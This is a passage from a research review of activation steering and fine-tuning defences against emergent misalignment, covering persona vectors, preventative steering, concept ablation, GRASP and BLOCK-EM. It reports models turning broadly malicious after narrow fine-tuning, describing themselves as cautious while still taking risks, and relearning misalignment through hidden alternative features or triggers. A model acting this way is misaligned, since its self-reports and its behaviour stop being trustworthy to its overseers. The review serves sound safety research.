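Most tests so far measure whether a text expresses the concept. Judges rate this in AXBENCH, SteerEval and the work of Scherbakov and colleagues. In one example from Scherbakov's team, a model wrote a short post about whether people can change their economic circumstances. When steered towards "hardiness", it wrote that anyone can break free, and when steered towards "helplessness", that people are often stuck. The evidence about social mobility was the same both times. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering very strongly towards "lying" made the model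 favour words such as "thieves", "absurd" and "truth". One might use these words to write about lies without saying anything false.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection from 2026, has more extreme cases. It records how Qwen3 8B answers "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons is pushed up and then down. About 4 percent of the replies name someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron makes the model reply that it is a smallpox virus, though it is still a language model. A language model sorted the replies and no person has checked its labels, but the smallpox reply needs little interpretation.

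Steering that changes how a model describes itself may not change how it behaves. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. They compared nine ways of computing the direction in four models. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A model steered towards caution could therefore say it was cautious when asked, yet take as many risks as before.

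To test whether a steered model tracks a fact, researchers would need pairs of inputs that differ in that fact. Suppose steering raises the share of dangerous medical cases a model flags from 45 to 90 percent. If it also raises the share of harmless cases flagged from 10 to 85 percent, steering has mostly made the model flag more cases, whether or not they are dangerous. If the share of harmless cases flagged stays near 10 percent, steering has helped the model act on a difference between the cases.

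The same direction can work better for detecting a concept than for steering. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how closely a model's state matched each direction, without adding anything to it. For every one of their 1,036 pairs, they found real conversations or web pages that clearly expressed it. In all three models, the reading for "fear" rose as failures accumulated on impossible coding tasks. They warn that a high reading may come from a related direction, so it is evidence for a concept, not proof. Still, a reading changes with the input, unlike the constant push used in steering.

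Some methods connect the two by making the strength of the push depend on the model's state. A neuron's activation a already depends on the context, but steering with the neuron's output vector replaces a with a constant. Astra's edit of the small Qwen model kept the dependence, so the push against repetition grew or shrank with the model's current state. Wang and colleagues then improved on the edit by training a second vector to detect when to push. The direction of the push came from people's complaint about looping, but the second vector was learned from data, so it could pick up a shortcut like any other detector.

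## Adding or removing concept directions during training

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model returns to its old behaviour as soon as the steering stops. Some methods instead add or remove a concept direction during training, so that the effect stays in the weights after engineers stop intervening.

Repairing a model after training may work only partly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering the model towards honesty made it more honest than the original on a separate test, but still left 21 to 24 percent of its answers misaligned. An honesty direction may not have been suited to correcting some of those answers. Intervening during training could also remove the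 need to search for a concept later, if it puts the concept in a known place.

### Giving "red" a fixed place

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with colours. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from them. Each input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The network turns it into four numbers, z, and rescales them into a vector of length 1, ẑ = z/‖z‖, so only the direction of z matters.

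The researchers reserved the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. In its simplest form, the training loss is

‖x − y‖² + λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × (1 − ẑ·v)

where x is the original colour and y the rebuilt one. The last term, the anchor, applies only to examples labelled "red". It is zero when ẑ points along v, 0.5 when the two are 60 degrees apart, and 2 when they are opposite. The separation term averages (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 to that average before division by the number of pairs, and a pair at 0.9 adds almost nothing, so the term only stops representations from piling up in one spot.

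About 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09 percent) had the label. The labels were also noisy, because a program assigned them at random, to pure red 8 percent of the time and to orange less than 1 percent. The supervision was less sparse than the 0.09 percent suggests, because the data contained only 512 different colours, each drawn about 188 times. Pure red alone would have received the label about 15 times.

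### Suppressing red and deleting it

With red in a known place, there are two ways to remove it. *Suppression* subtracts the part of the representation that points towards red while the network runs:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ·v)v

*Deletion* permanently zeroes the weights that produce and use the first of the four numbers. The error in rebuilding a colour was close to zero beforehand, and the table shows how much each method raised it. For comparison, rebuilding red as medium grey would give an error of 0.25, and rebuilding it as a random colour would give 0.33 on average.

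| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: deletion | Anchor and repulsion: suppression | Anchor and repulsion: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After suppression, the error for each colour grew roughly with the square of its similarity to red. By the paper's formula, pure orange's similarity is two-thirds that of red itself, so its error should rise about four-ninths as much as red's. That seems reasonable for colours, but suppressing a dangerous skill in this way would also impair any useful skill close to it.

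Deletion also ruined cyan, the opposite of red, because the network represented it at the other end of the same axis. Suppression spared cyan because the researchers applied it only to representations on red's side. To make deletion selective, they trained a second network that represented each colour with five numbers instead of four, and added terms that pushed every colour off the red axis early in training. The anchor then pulled red back onto that axis.

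These results come from the most selective of 60 training runs for each design. In the best run with repulsion, similarity to red explained 98 percent of the variation in damage after deletion. The average over all runs was 86 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppression was more dependable. The researchers also hand-tuned schedules for varying the loss weights during training, because they found no fixed weights that worked well.

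*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later post about the method, promotes it to AI companies partly by claiming that geometry gives an analytical bound on the side effects of deletion. This claim is too strong, because the values 0.25 and 0.33 are estimates of the error for red, and the measured error slightly exceeded both. Neither value limits the damage to other colours, and the effect on cyan became known only when it was measured.

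### From four numbers to a language model

Their layer sizes suggest that the two networks have only about 260 and 410 adjustable weights, while Steerling-8B, itself a small language model, has 8 billion. All the colour network's information about its input has to pass through four or five numbers, which leaves little room for a second copy of red. A language model has far more room and can also use information from earlier tokens, so a concept deleted in one place might survive in another.

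Labels would also be harder to get, because no formula can calculate whether a paragraph is deceptive the way one can calculate how red a colour is. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* suggests labelling whole passages automatically and relying on the method's tolerance for noise. It identifies trying the method on language models' architecture as the most pressing next test.

The post also answers the objection, which simulus raised about Steerling-8B, that anchoring trains a model on the tool people use to inspect it. It says the anchor does not penalise the model for representing red and only encourages it to do so in a particular place. This removes one training pressure to hide the concept. But the loss also does not penalise a second copy elsewhere, and deleting the concept as a safety measure would work only if there were no such copy.

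### Adding a bad trait to keep a model from learning it

Researchers have tried related methods on language models during fine-tuning, mostly to prevent *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered this problem in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a shortcut, in which the model learned both to write insecure code and to act like someone hiding bad intentions because every training example combined the two. When Betley's team framed similar insecure code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

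Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed *preventative steering* in Anthropic's 2025 work on *persona vectors*, which are concept directions for character traits. To keep a model from becoming evil, they add the "evil" direction to its internal state throughout fine-tuning, then stop adding it when the model is deployed.

Simple arithmetic shows why adding a vector during training might work. Suppose matching the training answers requires 5 units of evil. The weights supply w units and the added vector supplies a, so training adjusts w until w + a = 5. Without the vector, w ends at 5. If the vector supplies 5 units, w stays at 0, and if it supplies 7, w falls to −2. The user gets the model without the vector, so only w remains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same basic explanation.

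Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5 7B, using data from the persona vectors project. The most extreme training data consisted of openly malicious replies to ordinary questions. A language model rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions were, on a scale from 0 to 100. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most extreme data, the score was 91.7. Preventative steering lowered it to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. With milder training data, strength 2 was enough to reduce the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

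The protection was not very selective. In another test, the malicious replies were all in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still have learned. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99.4 percent of the model's text was in capitals, compared with only 50.8 percent with preventative steering at strength 2. Strengths of 3 or more nearly eliminated the evil trait but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

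### Testing the explanation

Another possible explanation, besides the arithmetic, is that the model treats the vector as a cue and learns to be evil only when the cue is present. If so, any distinctive vector should protect the model, but a random one of the same length left 98 percent of the evil in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95 percent. Cues did play some part, though, because most of the remaining evil disappeared when Grant and colleagues tested a protected model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

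At low strengths, the vector makes malicious text easier to predict, which may protect the model by leaving it less to learn from that text. At strength 2, however, the vector made the training text harder to predict than it was without the vector, yet the protection was stronger. This fits the case in which the vector supplies 7 units and training has to move the weights in the opposite direction. After training, the protected model's internal state was also less aligned with the evil direction than the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had made it more aligned.

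In the most direct test, Grant and colleagues changed the training signal. For one pass through the data, they controlled which way training pushed the model's internal state along the evil direction, without adding a vector.

| Training data | Push along the evil direction | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Malicious | Always away from evil | 0.5 |
| Malicious | None | 89.6 |
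| Normal | Unchanged | 0.0 |
| Normal | Always towards evil | 97.7 |

Forcing the push along a random direction had no such effect, so the evil direction clearly matters. But the simple explanation doesn't fit the third row. If evil lay only along this direction, removing the push should have kept the model from learning it, but it made almost no difference. The model must be able to learn the trait in other ways. Preventative steering also kept part of its effect when the researchers removed the push, so it does more than cancel movement along this direction. Forcing the push towards evil also made many answers incoherent, so those scores are better evidence of whether the trait rose or fell than of how much it changed.

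Across six traits and three further models, preventative steering always reduced the unwanted trait, though sometimes not by much. The hallucination score, for example, fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. The main alternative is *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and removes it after training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the evil score was 0.9 with inoculation prompting and 55.8 with preventative steering. Preventative steering was much better than inoculation prompting at reducing a trait that a model already had.

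### Protection in other domains

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested preventative steering on the kind of accidental spread that Betley's team had found (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with 5,400 examples each. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions like those in the training data. A high figure on the training-like questions means the model learned what the data taught.

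| Training data | General: ordinary | General: with vector | Same domain: ordinary | Same domain: with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Preventative steering cut misalignment on general questions by an average of 97 percent and made the answers more coherent. In three of the four domains, it also kept the model from learning much of the bad advice, which shows again that the method blocks more than the unwanted spread. Performance on harmless tasks did not suffer. The model learned arithmetic with swapped symbols about as well as before, and its score on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6 to 48.8 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, though the improvement in Faroese recurred in repeat runs.

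In reinforcement learning, however, adding the evil vector kept a smaller Qwen model from improving at school mathematics. With ordinary training, its score rose from 66 to 91 percent. With the vector at strength 1, the score did not improve, and at strength 5 it fell to 38 percent. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and the vector makes those attempts worse.

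Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results without a concept direction, by mixing 5 percent ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data. They chose examples that misaligned models predicted especially poorly. This reduced general misalignment by 94 percent, and the model could still learn the narrow task. Proposals to use preventative steering in supervised fine-tuning need to be compared with this method.

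### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. People identify directions that stand for an unwanted concept, and a program removes them from the model's internal state at every step of fine-tuning, using the same subtraction that suppressed red. The later layers receive the same internal state however much of a removed direction the earlier layers produce. Producing more of it cannot improve the model's answers, so training does not encourage it. After fine-tuning, the program stops removing the directions, and the model can again use whatever it represented along them before.

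Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The second column gives the share of coherent replies to general questions that were misaligned. The third gives how often the model wrote vulnerable code, the skill it was supposed to learn. Before fine-tuning, it wrote vulnerable code 39.9 percent of the time.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
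|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The two versions of concept ablation differ in how they find candidate directions. The more protective one improved the skill by 45 percentage points, compared with 54 for ordinary fine-tuning.

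Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think ablation has this drawback because it removes everything along the direction, including information the task needs. Their method, GRASP, blocks only new learning. They fine-tune the model once normally, find the main direction of change in each set of weights, then start again, subtracting that direction from every update. GRASP also worked on a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, reducing misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 percent without making the model worse at the task.

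GRASP resembles the method Grant and colleagues used to remove the push towards evil, but theirs barely helped. The two results may be compatible, because the training data differed. Grant's data taught only malice, whereas in the GRASP experiment malice was a by-product of learning to code. Training puts less pressure on a model to learn malice by another route when its task does not require it. The methods also block different things, since GRASP acts on the weights and Grant's team acted on the model's internal state.

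Two other tests show how much the choice of directions matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned a medical language model while blocking some of its concepts. Blocking concepts related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number related to mortality made them worse. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used concept ablation to try to remove the biases that narrow training leaves in a model's internal state, but substantial bias remained in every model. The five directions it removed were computed from the difference that fine-tuning made, so the experiment did not test directions chosen by people.

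### Concepts that nobody chose

GRASP does not need anyone to name the concept either, which is useful when nobody has foreseen the problem, as with emergent misalignment. But it therefore removes whatever dominates the change in the weights, which could be the task itself if the task is simple. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the directions before removing them.

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) describes a way to make a model better at predicting text by mixing discovered concepts into it. A sparse autoencoder extracts the concepts from an existing language model. A new model then learns to predict them and mixes them into its internal state as it trains. Unlike the labels used to train Steerling-8B, these concepts have no names at first. The procedure selects concepts that help predict text, and a harmful stereotype can help just as a fact can.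 The method may produce a better language model, but it doesn't let people choose which variables the model relies on.

### When training continues

Blocking a direction may only delay what a model learns. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried their method with an evil direction computed from labelled answers. After one pass through the data, 0.6 percent of answers were misaligned. After two passes, with the block still in place, 3.3 percent were misaligned, close to the 4.0 percent from ordinary fine-tuning. The model had also learned less of the coding task after one pass, so slower learning may explain part of the early success. With GRASP, the misalignment rate stayed at zero for three passes.

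Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, investigated how misalignment returns. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features that could cause misaligned answers in Llama 3.1 8B when strengthened and reduce them when weakened. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

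λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current value and z₀ its value in the original model. On average over six kinds of harmful training data, this reduced misalignment by 93 percent, made 2.7 percentage points more answers incoherent, and lowered performance on the training task by 4 percent. It offered a better trade-off than preventative steering in the same comparison. Penalising random features did not work.

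Misalignment gradually came back with further passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not stop it. But when the researchers replaced the internal state at the penalised layer with the original model's, the misaligned answers disappeared. The model had evidently learned to use other features, at that layer or earlier, that had the same effect. The researchers searched again and found some of them, and blocking these along with the original set kept misalignment lower.

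Stopping fine-tuning earlier may be a simpler remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, when a model has nearly finished learning its task. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested developed it consistently. When models were fine-tuned on medical data, stopping early prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases.

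A model that passes the usual tests may still misbehave in some contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations in production use. The mitigations made misalignment rarer but also made it depend on triggers, some of which were harmless prompts. The system prompt also affected Grant and colleagues' models, which is another reason to test a protected model in many settings.

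People who download a model can also fine-tune it again without the protection. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that this undoes a different defence, which penalises a model for drifting from its original answers. After a little training without that penalty, misalignment spread again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept their own penalty on throughout the longer runs, so their results apply to models trained with it in place. A model may change faster if its owner removes the penalty.
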